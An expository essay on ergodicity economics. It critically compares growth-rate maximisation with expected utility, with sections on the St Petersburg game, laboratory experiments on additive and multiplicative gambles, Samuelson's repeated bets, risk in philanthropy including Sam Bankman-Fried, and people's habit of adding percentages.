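Peters (2019), in *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics*, argues that expected wealth is irrelevant to most individual decisions. It would matter to someone who pooled their results with a very large group. Anyone else who uses it is averaging over copies of themselves in parallel worlds, whose winnings they can never collect. Because a person lives through only one sequence of events, Peters proposes that they choose whatever makes their wealth grow fastest over time.

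People already compare growth rates when nothing is uncertain. They choose a job that pays $2,000 a month over an otherwise identical one that pays $12,000 a year, although $2,000 is the smaller payment. They also choose a savings account that pays 1 percent a month over one that pays 4 percent a year. The jobs add fixed sums to wealth while interest multiplies the account balance, so the growth rate is in dollars per year for the jobs and log returns per year for the accounts. Peters extends both comparisons to uncertain prospects by averaging the growth rates.

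On this view, the same person can look brave or timid depending on the gamble. Someone who wants fast growth will accept any additive gamble with a positive expected value, but will refuse to stake everything on the multiplicative coin. An economist who saw only these choices might infer linear utility from the first and logarithmic utility from the second. Peters writes, "Perhaps people aren't so different, but their circumstances are." Rich people also look braver than poor people when both face the same dollar bet, because the bet risks a smaller fraction of their wealth.

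Peters and Adamou (2026), in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, argue that people who maximise expected utility don't maximise utility. If utility is linear, staking everything on the multiplicative coin raises expected utility by 5 percent a toss, yet the player's actual utility almost surely approaches zero in the long run. That is correct, but it counts against the player only if we judge a strategy by what almost surely happens in the long run, a standard Samuelson rejected.

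### Where the logarithm comes from

Peters and Adamou look for a function of wealth whose random steps have the same average and the same spread however rich the person is. They call it the ergodicity transformation. It replaces the utility function, and one can derive it from the way wealth moves:

1. Suppose that wealth x typically swings by an amount b(x) in a short period.
2. A function v(x) then swings by about v′(x) × b(x), where v′ is the slope of v.
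3. For these swings to be the same size at every level of wealth, v′(x) must be proportional to 1/b(x).

If wealth swings by the same sum at every level, v is linear. If the swings are proportional to wealth x, the slope of v is proportional to 1/x, so v is the logarithm. Bernoulli used the same equation, but his reason was that an extra coin matters less to someone who already has many.

| Size of the swings at wealth x | Transformation | How an economist would describe the person |
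|---|---|---|
| The same at every x | x | Risk-neutral |
| Proportional to √x | √x | Mildly risk-averse |
| Proportional to x | ln x | Risk-averse |
| Proportional to e^(−x) | e^x | Risk-seeking |

The last row describes an unusual world in which large fortunes barely fluctuate. Poor people there have good reason to gamble, because anyone who gets rich will probably stay rich.

The method also requires the average gain to be proportional to wealth whenever the swings are. A pure investor meets this condition, and someone who lives on wages and has no investments fits the additive case. But someone who saves a fixed salary in a fund of shares fits neither, because their swings are proportional to wealth and part of their gain is not. No function of this person's wealth changes in steps with both a constant average and a constant spread. The logarithm may still describe their distant future,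 once the salary is negligible next to the fund, but many people retire before then.

### The St Petersburg game

Ergodicity economics began with a puzzle that Nicolas Bernoulli, Daniel's cousin, posed in 1713. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The game pays $1 if this happens on the first toss, $2 on the second, $4 on the third, and so on. The game ends on toss n with probability 1/2ⁿ and pays 2^(n−1) dollars, so each possible length adds 50 cents to the expected value. The total is infinite, yet hardly anyone would pay much to play.

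A player who wants the highest growth rate compares the logarithm of wealth before and after the game. With wealth W and a ticket price P, the growth rate is:

½ ln((W − P + 1)/W) + ¼ ln((W − P + 2)/W) + ⅛ ln((W − P + 4)/W) + …

The highest acceptable price makes this sum zero. It is $4.36 for someone with $100, $7.62 for someone with $10,000 and $10.94 for a millionaire. Logarithmic utility gives the same prices. (Peters and Gell-Mann point out that Daniel Bernoulli calculated something slightly different, adding the expected gain from a free ticket to the loss from paying for it. That method gives $4.20 for someone with $100. Laplace later used the sum above.)

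The time-average argument depends on how the game repeats. If the dollar payouts stay the same each time, the gamble is additive, and under the programme's own rule the player should use the expected change in wealth, which is infinite. To get the logarithm, Peters and Gell-Mann assume that the price and payouts scale with the player's current wealth, which they defend as closer to how real fortunes change. But the usual version of the game has no such scaling. In the additive version, a player who paid $10 a game would need hundreds of thousands of games before the payouts typically covered the cost, and most players would go broke first.

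In 1934 the mathematician Karl Menger argued that logarithmic utility solves only this game. If payouts rise fast enough, the expected logarithm is infinite too, so he concluded that utility must have an upper limit. Peters and Gell-Mann reply that someone maximising growth would never pay more than their wealth plus the smallest payout, because a higher price could bankrupt them.

Their reply limits the price a player should pay, but the limit can still be recklessly high. Suppose the game pays e^(2ⁿ) dollars when heads first appears on toss n, so the first four possible payouts are about $7, $55, $2,981 and $8.9 million. The growth rate is infinite at any price below the limit their reply sets. By that measure, someone with $10,000 should be willing to pay all of it to play, despite a seven in eight chance of losing at least 70 percent.

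Peters and Gell-Mann also observe that real sums of money are finite, which is a better answer. But this also solves the problem for someone who maximizes expected money. If the bank in Bernoulli's game can pay at most 2³⁰ dollars, or about $1 billion, a ticket has an expected value of only $16.

### Does expected utility assume ergodicity?

Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem*, answer that expected utility assumes nothing about time averages or parallel worlds. It ranks uncertain prospects, including those a person faces only once. The expected utility need not equal the utility of any possible outcome, just as no roll of a die gives the average, 3.5. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard justification, which derives the probability-weighted average of utilities from conditions on consistent preferences.

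The growth rate is itself an expected value. To calculate −0.053 for the multiplicative coin, a player gives heads and tails on the next toss half the weight each, even though only one of them will happen. Peters can justify this average by its long-run behaviour. Von Neumann and Morgenstern justify expected utility by conditions for consistent preferences, and anyone who accepts those conditions can use it without appealing to the long run.

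Leaving aside a player who dies right after the toss, Peters and Gell-Mann doubt that one-off gambles exist, because every result affects what a person can do next. For example, someone who loses a house cannot bet it again. But expected utility theory can account for these later consequences, because it can be used to value whole sequences of choices.

Peters's strongest examples show that people don't maximise expected money. Most people, for instance, would refuse to bet their house, car and savings on the +50/−40 coin. But Bernoulli had already made that point in 1738, and economists gave up the rule long ago. Doctor and colleagues add that research on finance routinely uses log returns and volatility, and that many economists prefer theories that depart from expected utility, because experiments have contradicted it for decades.

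The programme's agreement with logarithmic utility also limits what it can add. *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience* (Toda, 2023) compares growth maximisation with expected utility for an investor who divides money between shares and cash. The growth-maximiser puts the Kelly stake in shares, while someone with power utility puts in the Kelly stake divided by η. Here η measures risk aversion (1 − γ in the previous section) and is 0 for linear utility, 1 for logarithmic utility and 2 for −1/W. If shares beat cash by 5 percent a year with volatility of 20 percent, the growth-maximiser borrows to hold 125 percent of their wealth in shares. An investor with η of 2 holds 62.5 percent, and one with η of 4 holds 31 percent.

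If these investors have the same opportunities and no other income, all but one of them are mistaken under the growth rule. Expected utility theory can describe them all, although researchers have to infer each person's η from their choices. Peters considers this a weakness, because a theory with an adjustable function for each person can fit almost anything afterwards. That is a fair criticism of the theory's ability to predict choices, but people do differ. Doctor and colleagues cite an experiment with 2,939 people in 30 countries, one of thousands of studies that found differences between individuals.

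### Finite lives

Doctor and colleagues give an example in which the growth rate ranks two prospects the wrong way round. Someone has $10,000 and will go through three rounds of one of these processes:

- Process A divides wealth by 1,000 every round, for certain.
- Process B multiplies wealth by 10 with probability 99.99 percent, and otherwise divides it by 10^200,000.

Process A leaves a thousandth of a cent, while process B leaves $10 million with a probability of 99.97 percent. But a growth-maximiser should choose A, because its growth rate, measured in powers of ten, is −3 a round, compared with about −19 for B, whose rare disaster dominates the average.

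Those numbers are absurd, but a possible total loss has the same effect. A one in a billion chance of losing everything gives a growth rate of minus infinity, so it ranks below a certain loss of 99.9 percent. That ranking makes sense in an endless game, where the total loss will eventually happen, but not over three rounds, where it almost certainly won't. Logarithmic utility produces the same ranking, but expected utility theory allows other utility functions that don't.

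Peters and Adamou's formal criterion is to prefer whichever process will almost surely have produced more wealth after a long enough wait, with no limit on how long that wait can be. Suppose someone must choose between saving $1,000 a month without interest and leaving $100 in an account that grows by 1 percent a year, continuously compounded. The criterion favours the account because exponential growth eventually overtakes linear growth, even though that would take nearly 1,200 years here.

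People also want to spend their money. Toda describes an investor who lives through youth, middle age and retirement, earns an income, and decides in each period how much to consume and how much to hold in shares. Economists can solve this problem once they specify a utility function for consumption. The growth rate has no term for the value of consumption, so maximising it, taken literally, means spending nothing. Peters and Adamou's 2026 model still maximises wealth alone.

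Peters calls growth maximisation a null model, a simple starting point that leaves out the many complications of an individual's life. That starting point is useful for a fund that reinvests everything. But spending, retirement and death are central to most people's financial decisions, and adding them requires some way to compare money at different times.

The growth rate also depends on what counts as wealth. If someone leaves $100 in an account that follows the +50/−40 coin for 100 tosses, the account has an 86 percent chance of losing money. But if they have $100,000 in total, opening the account raises the expected logarithm of their total wealth by about as much as a certain 1 percent gain would. They can lose at most $100, while a lucky run could make them rich. A rule that rejects the account because its own growth rate is negative would therefore lower the expected growth rate of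 their total wealth.

### Experiments with two kinds of gamble

In *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2021) tested whether people change how they value money when gambles switch from additive to multiplicative. The Copenhagen researchers studied 18 people on two days. Each day, participants started with 1,000 Danish kroner (about $155) and watched images that changed their wealth. On one day, each of nine images added or subtracted a fixed sum, and on the other, each of nine new images multiplied wealth by a fixed factor, from roughly a half to two.

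Participants then made 312 choices a day between two gambles. Each gamble was a pair of images with equal chances. The researchers hid the results and, at the end of the day, applied ten of them, chosen at random, to the participant's money.

Meder and colleagues used these choices to estimate η separately for each day. If people maximise growth, η should be 0 for additive gambles and 1 for multiplicative ones. The most likely values were 0.15 and 1.15, respectively, and η rose by an average of 1.00, with a 95 percent interval from 0.83 to 1.17. All 18 participants were more cautious with multiplicative gambles.

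A simpler count gives weaker support for the additive half of the prediction. In 25 of the choices each day, one gamble had the higher expected linear utility and the other had the higher expected logarithmic utility. Participants took the logarithmic option in 72 percent of these choices on the multiplicative day and 49 percent on the additive day, so they showed no real preference for the linear option on the additive day.

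Doctor and colleagues criticised an early version of this study. Participants could not see their running wealth, and they received only the final amount, which depended on a random selection of their choices. Multiplicative results are also harder to work out, so participants may have chosen cautiously because they felt less sure of the odds.

In a Brussels study, Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2022, *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents*) showed 81 people the actual numbers and gave each of them 80 choices between two bets, half additive and half multiplicative. Except in ten easy checks, the two bets had the same expected value, but one was safer. In the multiplicative choices, the safer bet therefore had the higher growth rate. Some participants saw a running clock, which put them under mild time pressure.

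In the multiplicative gambles, people with a clock chose the safer bet significantly more often than people without one, but the clock made no detectable difference in the additive gambles. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues take this as a sign that intuition favours growth. But their test compares people with and without a clock, so it doesn't measure whether anyone became more cautious when the gambles became multiplicative. They also gave prizes only to the six participants with the most money at the end, which rewards risk-taking.

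Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk*, repeated the Copenhagen experiment with improvements. They registered their analysis plan in advance and included 58 people after excluding ten. Participants always saw their current wealth, which started at 1,000 points in each session and changed after every choice. They watched 135 image effects and made 160 choices per session, with 2.2 seconds for each choice. Their pay was proportional to their final points, averaging 500 kroner (about $75) with a maximum of 5,000 kroner.

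| Study | Participants | Choices per person | η, additive | η, multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meder and colleagues | 18 | 624 | 0.15 | 1.15 |
| Vanhoyweghen and colleagues | 81 | 80 | Not estimated | Not estimated |
| Skjold and colleagues | 58 | 320 | 0.10 | 1.06 |
| Prediction of growth maximisation | | | 0 | 1 |

In the new study, the 95 percent intervals for η were −0.08 to 0.27 for additive gambles and 0.66 to 1.46 for multiplicative ones. All 58 participants had a higher estimate in the multiplicative session. This is weaker evidence than 58 separate estimates would be, because the statistical model uses the whole group's choices to estimate each person's η, which pulls the estimates together.

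People who were more cautious than others in one session also tended to be more cautious in the other, with a correlation of 0.44. Skjold and colleagues conclude that a complete theory must account for both circumstances and personal traits. This is more modest than Peters's 2019 suggestion that people may not differ much.

### Does the shift decide between the theories?

The shift from about 0 to about 1 is strong evidence against a narrow version of expected utility, in which a person applies the same utility function to their game money at every choice. Skjold and colleagues say that this is the version they test. Growth maximisation predicted the direction and size of the change in advance, so Toda's charge that the programme makes hardly any testable predictions no longer seems fair.

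But expected utility theory normally applies to what people finally receive, and a fixed utility for the final payment can produce different choices along the way if the payment is limited. Imagine 100 tosses of the multiplicative coin, with a payout of at most ten times the starting sum. Someone who stakes everything on each toss has an expected payout of 0.8 times the starting sum, while someone who stakes 35 percent each time can expect 3.2 times. A player with linear utility should therefore bet cautiously, although they would stake everything if there were no limit. Both Copenhagen experiments limited payments, and in the earlier one the maximum for a day was twice the starting money. It isn't clear how much participants thought about these limits.

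Growth maximisation has a similar problem with what counts as wealth. The average payment of $75 is a tiny part of most adults' wealth, so a participant who wanted their real wealth to grow would value the payment almost linearly in both sessions. An η of 1 makes sense only if people treat the points in the game as their entire wealth. Meder and colleagues acknowledge that their result covers only money in the game, not wealth outside the laboratory.

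A simple shortcut could also produce the shift without any sense of growth. In the first Copenhagen experiment, the nine additive images were evenly spaced in kroner and the nine multiplicative images on a logarithmic scale. A participant who learned only to rank the images from 1 to 9, and chose the pair with the higher total rank, would appear to have linear utility on the additive day and logarithmic utility on the multiplicative day.

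The shortcut of adding ranks still works in the second experiment, where the spacing was less regular. Skjold and colleagues used 126 different pairs of gambles in each session, and the total ranks differ in 92 of them. In all 92, adding ranks leads to the same choice as linear utility in the additive session and logarithmic utility in the multiplicative one. Skjold and colleagues did rule out some other simple habits, such as sticking with the same side after a win.

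A better test would space the images unevenly, so that adding ranks and maximising growth lead to different choices. It would also pay participants without a limit. It could include gambles whose swings are proportional to the square root of wealth. For these, growth maximisation predicts an η of 0.5, while a fixed utility function predicts the same η the person showed before.

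## When is expected value still the right guide?

Expected value is a good guide when gains and losses are fixed sums that the player can afford, or when they are small compared with the player's wealth. It is also right for anyone who values each extra dollar as much as the last, as some donors say they do. Facing a gamble only once doesn't by itself make expected value the right guide.

### Fixed sums

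In the additive version of the coin toss, which pays $50 on heads and costs $40 on tails, the average result per toss approaches the expected $5 as the number of tosses grows. Over n tosses, the expected total is 5n dollars and its standard deviation is 45√n dollars, so the standard deviation of the average is $4.50 after 100 tosses and 45 cents after 10,000.

Collins also simulated this version, again with 10,000 people starting with $100 each. After 100 tosses the mean wealth was $609, the median was $600, and 87 percent of the players were ahead. The richest player had 0.04 percent of the group's money, compared with 70 percent in the multiplicative version. After 1,000 tosses everyone was ahead.

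These players could go into debt, and most of them needed to. In the first 100 tosses, 5,439 of the 10,000 ran out of money, and another 245 did so in the next 900. If players had to stop when they ran out, about 57 percent would have to quit before they could earn the $5 average, although every toss would still have an expected value of $5. The chance of ever running out roughly halves with every extra $140 a player has in reserve at the start, so it is about 8 percent with $500 and below 1 percent with $1,000.

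### Small stakes

When stakes are proportional to wealth, expected value still works well if the proportion is small. For a gamble with return X, staking a fraction ε of one's wealth gives:

growth rate ≈ ε × (average of X) − ½ε² × (average of X²)

The first term is the expected return on the stake. The second is roughly the volatility drag, which hardly matters when the stake is small, as the table shows for the +50/−40 coin.

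| Stake | Expected return per toss | Growth rate | Growth as a share of expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0.05 percent | 0.049 percent | 98 percent |
| 5 percent | 0.25 percent | 0.22 percent | 90 percent |
| 10 percent | 0.50 percent | 0.40 percent | 80 percent |
| 25 percent | 1.25 percent | 0.62 percent | 50 percent |
| 50 percent | 2.50 percent | 0 | 0 |

A small enough stake in a favourable gamble is worth taking under any smooth utility function, not just the logarithm, because a short enough piece of a smooth curve is almost straight. In *Risk and Uncertainty*, Samuelson recalls that the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam defined a coward as someone who refuses a bet at two-to-one odds even when he can choose his side of the coin. Samuelson corrected the definition to someone who refuses a *sufficiently small* bet of this kind. The exception is a person whose utility has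 a kink at their present wealth, so that the first dollar lost matters much more than the first dollar gained. Samuelson suggested that Ulam could have given such a person a dollar to move them off the kink, then tested them again.

Sharing a large gamble makes it small for each person. Suppose a project will gain $50 million or lose $40 million with equal probability. For a single owner worth $100 million, this is the +50/−40 coin, and someone with logarithmic utility should refuse it. If a million taxpayers with $100,000 each share the project, each has a bet of $50 against $40. The risk lowers the bet's value to each of them by about one cent, compared with an expected gain of $5. Samuelson made the same point about insurers. Insuring twice as many ships doubles the possible loss, but dividing the ships among more owners makes each owner safer. Lippman and Mamer prove that a risk-averse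 person who would refuse each of a series of favourable investments will take part in them as a member of a large enough syndicate.

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind concluded in 1970 that, when the public bears the risk, "the government should ignore uncertainty in evaluating public investments" (quoted in Gardner, 1979, *The Arrow-Lind Theorem in a Continuum Economy*). Their theorem requires each person's share of the investment's result to become negligible as the population grows, and the result to be independent of each person's other income.

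*A Note on the Arrow-Lind Theorem* (Foldes and Rees, 1977) argues that these conditions rarely hold. Returns on infrastructure rise and fall with national income, so taxpayers lose on such projects when they are already poorer. Public goods also break the first condition. If a flood barrier fails, every resident behind it suffers the full damage, however many there are. Even taxes can link a project to people's other income. An irrigation scheme raises farmers' earnings, the government taxes those earnings, and everyone else's taxes or services change as a result. Foldes and Rees conclude that governments can rely on the theorem only in very restricted circumstances.

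### A hundred bets instead of one

Around 1960, Samuelson offered some colleagues at lunch a bet on a coin toss. If they called it correctly they would win $200, and if not they would lose $100. One of them refused because he would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain, but said he would accept if Samuelson promised him a hundred such bets. (The sums were not trivial. Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, puts them at about $2,000 and $1,000 in today's money.)

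| Bets | Expected gain | Standard deviation | Chance of any loss | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | $150 | 50 percent | −$100 |
| 10 | $500 | $474 | 17 percent | −$1,000 |
| 100 | $5,000 | $1,500 | 1 in 2,300 | −$10,000 |
| 100, at a hundredth of the size | $50 | $15 | 1 in 2,300 | −$100 |

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman wrote that no sane person would turn down the hundred bets, as Stefánsson notes in *Is risk aversion irrational?* Samuelson argued that his colleague had misunderstood the law of large numbers. Repeating the bet a hundred times makes a loss less likely, but it also makes the largest possible loss a hundred times bigger. Samuelson thought his colleague should have asked for the option in the last row of the table, which has the same expected gain and worst result as the single bet but removes most of the risk.

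Samuelson proved that the colleague's two answers are inconsistent with expected utility if he would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth he might reach. Stefánsson sets out the argument from the last bet backwards:

1. After 99 bets, the colleague's wealth could be anywhere from $9,900 below its starting level to $19,800 above it.
2. If he would refuse a single bet everywhere in that range, he would refuse the hundredth, whatever had happened before.
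3. The ninety-ninth bet would then be the last, so he would refuse that too, and so on back to the first.

Committing to all hundred bets in advance doesn't help the colleague. Each bet lowers his expected utility whatever his wealth is at that point, so the whole series lowers it too. The Economist's *When does the case for long-term investment make sense?* (2018) compares him to a casino, which would not turn away a single $100 bet if it would accept a hundred of them.

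The proof is sound, but hardly anyone meets its condition. Under exponential utility, a person's wealth doesn't affect which bets they accept. Someone with this utility who refuses an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100 must also refuse an even chance of winning any sum, even a billion dollars, or losing $145. But under logarithmic utility, a person should accept the first bet if they own more than $200. Under the more cautious utility −1/W, where W is wealth, they should accept it if they own more than $400. A well-paid professor with either of the last two utilities would have accepted both the single bet and the series of a hundred.

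Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, showed that refusing one good bet but accepting a long series of them is consistent with expected utility, and "quite usual". According to Whelan, Ross's conditions are that losses can reduce utility by only a limited amount while gains can increase it without limit. Samuelson had similarly warned in a footnote that a long series might be acceptable if single bets become acceptable at higher wealth and losses at lower wealth are not infinitely bad.

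For an example based on the colleague's words, suppose he counts each dollar below his starting wealth as 2.5 dollars and each dollar above it as one, and that bankruptcy limits what he can lose.

- One bet is worth ½ × 200 − ½ × 250 = −25, so he refuses.
- Two bets are worth ¼ × 400 + ½ × 100 − ¼ × 500 = +25, so he accepts.

A hundred bets are worth almost the full $5,000 to the colleague. This doesn't contradict Samuelson's theorem, because he refuses the single bet only near his starting wealth. After a first win or a first loss, he would take another. But the example works only if he keeps comparing his wealth with his starting point. If he feels each loss as it happens, the kink moves to his current wealth after every bet, so each bet is worth −25 and the hundred together are worth −2,500.

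Someone with a standard utility function may even accept one bet but refuse a series of them. Whelan calculates that a person with utility −1/W, where W is wealth, needs $401 to accept one bet but $1,103 to accept eleven, because eleven losses would leave them with almost nothing. With $1,101, this person would accept one bet but refuse eleven.

Stefánsson defends the colleague differently, by questioning a principle that expected utility relies on: if you would refuse a hundredth bet whatever the result of the first 99, you should prefer 99 bets to 100 from the start. Someone who dislikes risk as such has a reason to reject this. After 99 tosses the last bet is a gamble on its own, but before the first toss it is a small part of a series that will almost certainly make money. On this view, refusing one bet and accepting a hundred need not be irrational, though it means giving up expected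 utility.

### Money for a large cause

Expected value seems most natural for things like lives, where each one counts the same however many there are. *Should we Maximize the Geometric Expectation?* describes a case in which only 1,000 people remain on earth. They can choose between a lottery with a 51 percent chance that everyone survives and a 49 percent chance that everyone dies, and one that saves exactly 500 of them at random. The first gives each person a slightly better chance of surviving. Someone who maximises the geometric mean number of survivors must choose the second, because any chance of zero survivors makes the geometric mean zero. The post doesn't treat that choice as obviously wrong. But the geometric rule also has the odd consequence that the value of saving ten lives depends on how many other people exist, even in distant galaxies.

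Some philanthropists apply expected value to money too. They argue that a second mansion adds little to a rich person's life, but a second million dollars for malaria nets saves about as many lives as the first. Tomasik (2016) accepts this for large charities that can easily expand, but recommends risk aversion for small new ones, which quickly run out of good uses for extra money.

Rob Wiblin, of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, at first overlooked this difference. In April 2022 he wrote that a donor offered either $1 billion for certain or a 10 percent chance of $15 billion should choose the gamble. In *Clarifications on diminishing returns and risk aversion in giving*, Wiblin (2022) called that advice something between an oversimplification and an error. An extra $15 billion would multiply total funding for the neglected causes in question by two to five, so the last grants would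 do much less good than the first. He would now lean towards the certain billion, but would still gamble if the choice were between $1 million and a 10 percent chance of $15 million.

A simple model in which every doubling of a cause's total funding does the same amount of good supports both answers. If other donors give $1 billion, the gamble for $15 million does 49 percent more expected good than the certain million, almost the 50 percent that expected value would suggest. The gamble for $15 billion does only 40 percent as much expected good as the certain billion, and it becomes the better choice only if other donors give more than about $11 billion. Wiblin's range for the increase in funding implies that they give between $4 billion and $15 billion, so the model doesn't settle the larger choice, which Wiblin also leaves open. One commenter on his post would take the larger gamble, arguing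 that there are good ways to spend much larger sums.

Donors' fortunes also tend to rise and fall together. Suppose 100 equal donors to one cause each stake everything on a 60 percent chance of doubling their money. If they toss separate coins, the cause ends up with about 120 percent of its original funding, give or take 10 percentage points. If one coin decides for all of them, the cause has a 40 percent chance of ending up with nothing. Giving a small share of a cause's funding justifies near risk-neutrality only when the rest of the funding doesn't depend on the same outcome. Wiblin points out that most donors take their risks through businesses, which do badly together in a recession.

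The third objection is that ruin can be worse than never having had the money. Once a foundation exists, people build careers and organisations around its grants, and losing the endowment leaves their work half finished. The simple calculation leaves out this harm because it values the worst outcome at zero.

### The case of Sam Bankman-Fried

Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and promised to give away nearly all his wealth, openly defended risk-neutrality. In an interview with 80,000 Hours (2022), he said that doing good has no diminishing returns, because "more good is more good", and that a donor could give at least $100 billion before risking running out of good uses for it. He completely agreed when the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that gambling $10 billion on an even chance of $20 billion or nothing would be madness for an individual but not so crazy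 for an altruist.

These claims are separate, because someone can be risk-neutral about the good they do and still be cautious with money if the second $10 billion would do less good than the first. The economist Tyler Cowen asked about the first claim in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022). He described a game with a 51 percent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 percent chance that everything disappears, and asked whether Bankman-Fried would keep playing double or nothing. Bankman-Fried wanted to assume that the two Earths would not interact, since people might have settled a reachable one anyway, and wondered how anyone could know the offer was real. With those caveats, he accepted the hypothetical. When Cowen objected that repeated play would lead to nonexistence, Bankman-Fried answered that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable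 existence".

Bankman-Fried was right that this is possible for a fixed number of rounds. After ten rounds, the average number of Earths is 1.22, and the chance that any survive is 1 in 840. But someone who values every additional Earth equally never has a reason to stop, and Cowen is right that endless double or nothing ends in ruin. The earlier objections don't apply here, because the game rules out diminishing returns and has no other donors. The remaining question is whether a tiny chance of a thousand Earths can make up for the near-certain loss of the only one. Bankman-Fried thought so, although he told Cowen that expected value calculations run into serious trouble once infinite amounts of happiness are possible.

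Bankman-Fried's own bets were less extreme than his theory. Elm Wealth's *A Missing Piece of the SBF Puzzle* (2022) quotes a Twitter thread from December 2020 about a bet with a 10 percent chance of paying 10,000 times the stake. For someone with $100,000, the Kelly stake is about $10,000. Bankman-Fried wrote that he would bet more like $50,000, because his utility was "closer to linear". But someone with linear utility would bet all $100,000. Someone with logarithmic utility would bet $50,000 if they had $500,000, which is far less than the trillions against which he said donors should weigh their decisions.

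Bankman-Fried also told 80,000 Hours in February 2022 that there was a less than 10 percent chance he would eventually give away under $1 billion. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November that year, and everyone working at its charitable fund resigned, according to the podcast page for *Sam Bankman-Fried on taking a high-risk approach to crypto and doing good* (2022).

FTX's collapse is a poor test of risk-neutral giving, because much of the money at risk belonged to customers, and an expected value calculation that counts only the donor's gains and losses leaves out theirs. Cowen (2024), in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*, reposted remarks by the sentencing judge, Lewis Kaplan, who mentioned the coin flip for the Earth but also said of the customers' money, "The funds were not his to use". Wiblin wrote that, if the news reports were accurate, FTX's risk-taking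 was immoral and not just unlucky.

### Decisions taken only once

Averages may matter even to people who take a gamble only once. Stefánsson considers someone deciding whether to buy a warranty for a new laptop. Sellers price warranties to make money, so buyers lose money on average. Stefánsson guesses that most people buying 100 laptops for a firm would skip the warranties, and asks whether someone buying a single laptop should do the same.

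Suppose a $1,000 laptop has a 5 percent chance of breaking and the warranty costs $80. The expected loss is $50. Someone with $20,000 and logarithmic utility should pay at most $51 for the warranty, so expected value gives nearly the right answer even for a single laptop. The buyer will face similar choices about phones, washing machines and rental cars. Over 100 choices like this one, declining the warranty every time saves $3,000 on average and has only a 6 percent chance of costing more than buying the warranties.

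Insuring a house is different. Suppose someone has $350,000 in total wealth, including a $300,000 house with a 0.2 percent chance of burning down this year. The expected loss is $600, but with logarithmic utility they should pay up to about $1,360 to insure it. They will probably never have a fire, so they can't count on good and bad years to even out. The size of the loss relative to their wealth matters here, not how many times they face it.

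Large gambles that each happen only once can still compound. Someone might stake most of what they own on a business, later on a house in one town, and later still on shares in their employer. Each gamble multiplies what the previous ones left, just as repeated tosses of the coin do. The philosopher Lara Buchak, whom Stefánsson quotes, argues that nobody can fully describe taking a bet without knowing which bets the person already holds and which choices will come later. A young person staking everything they own still has many of those choices ahead.

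This reasoning doesn't apply to a person's last financial decision, such as how to invest money that they will leave to others. No later gambles will multiply the result, so the long-run growth rate is no reason for caution. Expected value is the right guide if $10,000 will go to a large charity whose other donors don't share the same risk. But if the $10,000 is all that a surviving spouse will have to live on, losing it would hurt far more than doubling it would help.

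## How well do people and learning algorithms judge gambles that compound?

Most people judge compounding gambles badly. They tend to add percentages that they should multiply, which makes a volatile gamble look much safer over many rounds than it is. Even people with some training in finance often bet erratically on a coin they know favours them.

### Adding percentages

A shop that takes 20 percent off a $100 coat, and then another 25 percent off the reduced price, charges $60. The total discount is 40 percent, but Chen and Rao (2007), in *When Two Plus Two Is Not Equal to Four*, argue that many shoppers add the two figures and get 45 percent. If the two changes are a and b, written as decimals, the combined change is a + b + ab, and adding the percentages leaves out the ab term.

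| Two successive changes | Sum | Actual combined change |
|---|---|---|
| +30 percent, +25 percent | +55 percent | +62.5 percent |
| −30 percent, −25 percent | −55 percent | −47.5 percent |
| +40 percent, −25 percent | +15 percent | +5 percent |
| +25 percent, −40 percent | −15 percent | −25 percent |

Adding two percentage changes underestimates the final amount when both are gains or both are losses, and overestimates it when one is a gain and the other a loss. A person who adds percentages is in effect treating a multiplicative gamble as an additive one. For two tosses of the +50/−40 coin, starting from 100, they would get the expected value almost right but put the median at 110 instead of 90.

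Journalists make this mistake too. Chen and Rao quote an old New York Times report that a 5 percent pay rise had restored a quarter of an earlier 20 percent cut in Indianapolis building workers' wages. It had restored a fifth, because the rise applied to the lower wage. They also mention that Californian test scores fell 60 percent and then rose 70 percent, which pleased many people even though scores were still 32 percent below where they began.

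To test the idea, Chen and Rao asked 255 marketing students to compare pairs of changes, for example in petrol prices or fuel efficiency, with a single change of the same total size. The students made the error, and it affected their preferences. Chen and Rao then ran a trial in a shop, where two successive discounts brought in more buyers, revenue and profit than one equivalent discount.

Chen, Marmorstein and colleagues (2012), in *When More Is Less*, describe a related habit of ignoring the amount that a percentage applies to. In their shop experiment, packs with extra product free sold much better than packs with an equivalent price cut. The extra product looks more generous because, by the recovery formula, it takes 66.7 percent more product at the same price to match the unit price of a 40 percent discount.

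### A bet on where a price will end

*Hidden Skewness* (Ensthaler, Nottmeyer and colleagues, 2018) studied the same error with random gains and losses. The researchers told 69 students in Berlin about an asset that starts at 10,000 and gains 70 percent or loses 60 percent, with equal probability, in each of 12 periods. Its mean return is 5 percent a period, the same as the +50/−40 coin's, but its geometric mean return is −17.5 percent. Each student bet on one of five ranges for the final price and won €20 if a simulated price fell in that range.

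| Final price | Probability | Students who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6,400 | 80.6 percent | 6 percent |
| 6,400 to 12,800 | 0 | 28 percent |
| 12,800 to 19,200 | 12.1 percent | 43 percent |
| 19,200 to 25,600 | 0 | 17 percent |
| Above 25,600 | 7.3 percent | 6 percent |

With six gains and six losses, the price ends at 989, the median. It ends at 4,202 with seven gains, 17,858 with eight and 75,896 with nine. The price cannot end in the second or fourth range, so 31 of the 69 students chose a bet that could not win. The students' choices had an average expected payoff of €2.07, compared with €16.12 for the lowest range.

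These bets measure students' beliefs separately from their taste for risk. A student wins either €20 or nothing, so anyone who prefers more money should choose the range they think most likely, however cautious or bold they are. The Copenhagen gambling experiments described earlier could not separate the two as well. They also required much less foresight, because participants only had to choose between pairs of images and never had to predict where a long series would end.

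### Testing the additive explanation

Ensthaler and colleagues propose that people apply every percentage to the starting price:

perceived final price = starting price × (1 + sum of the returns)

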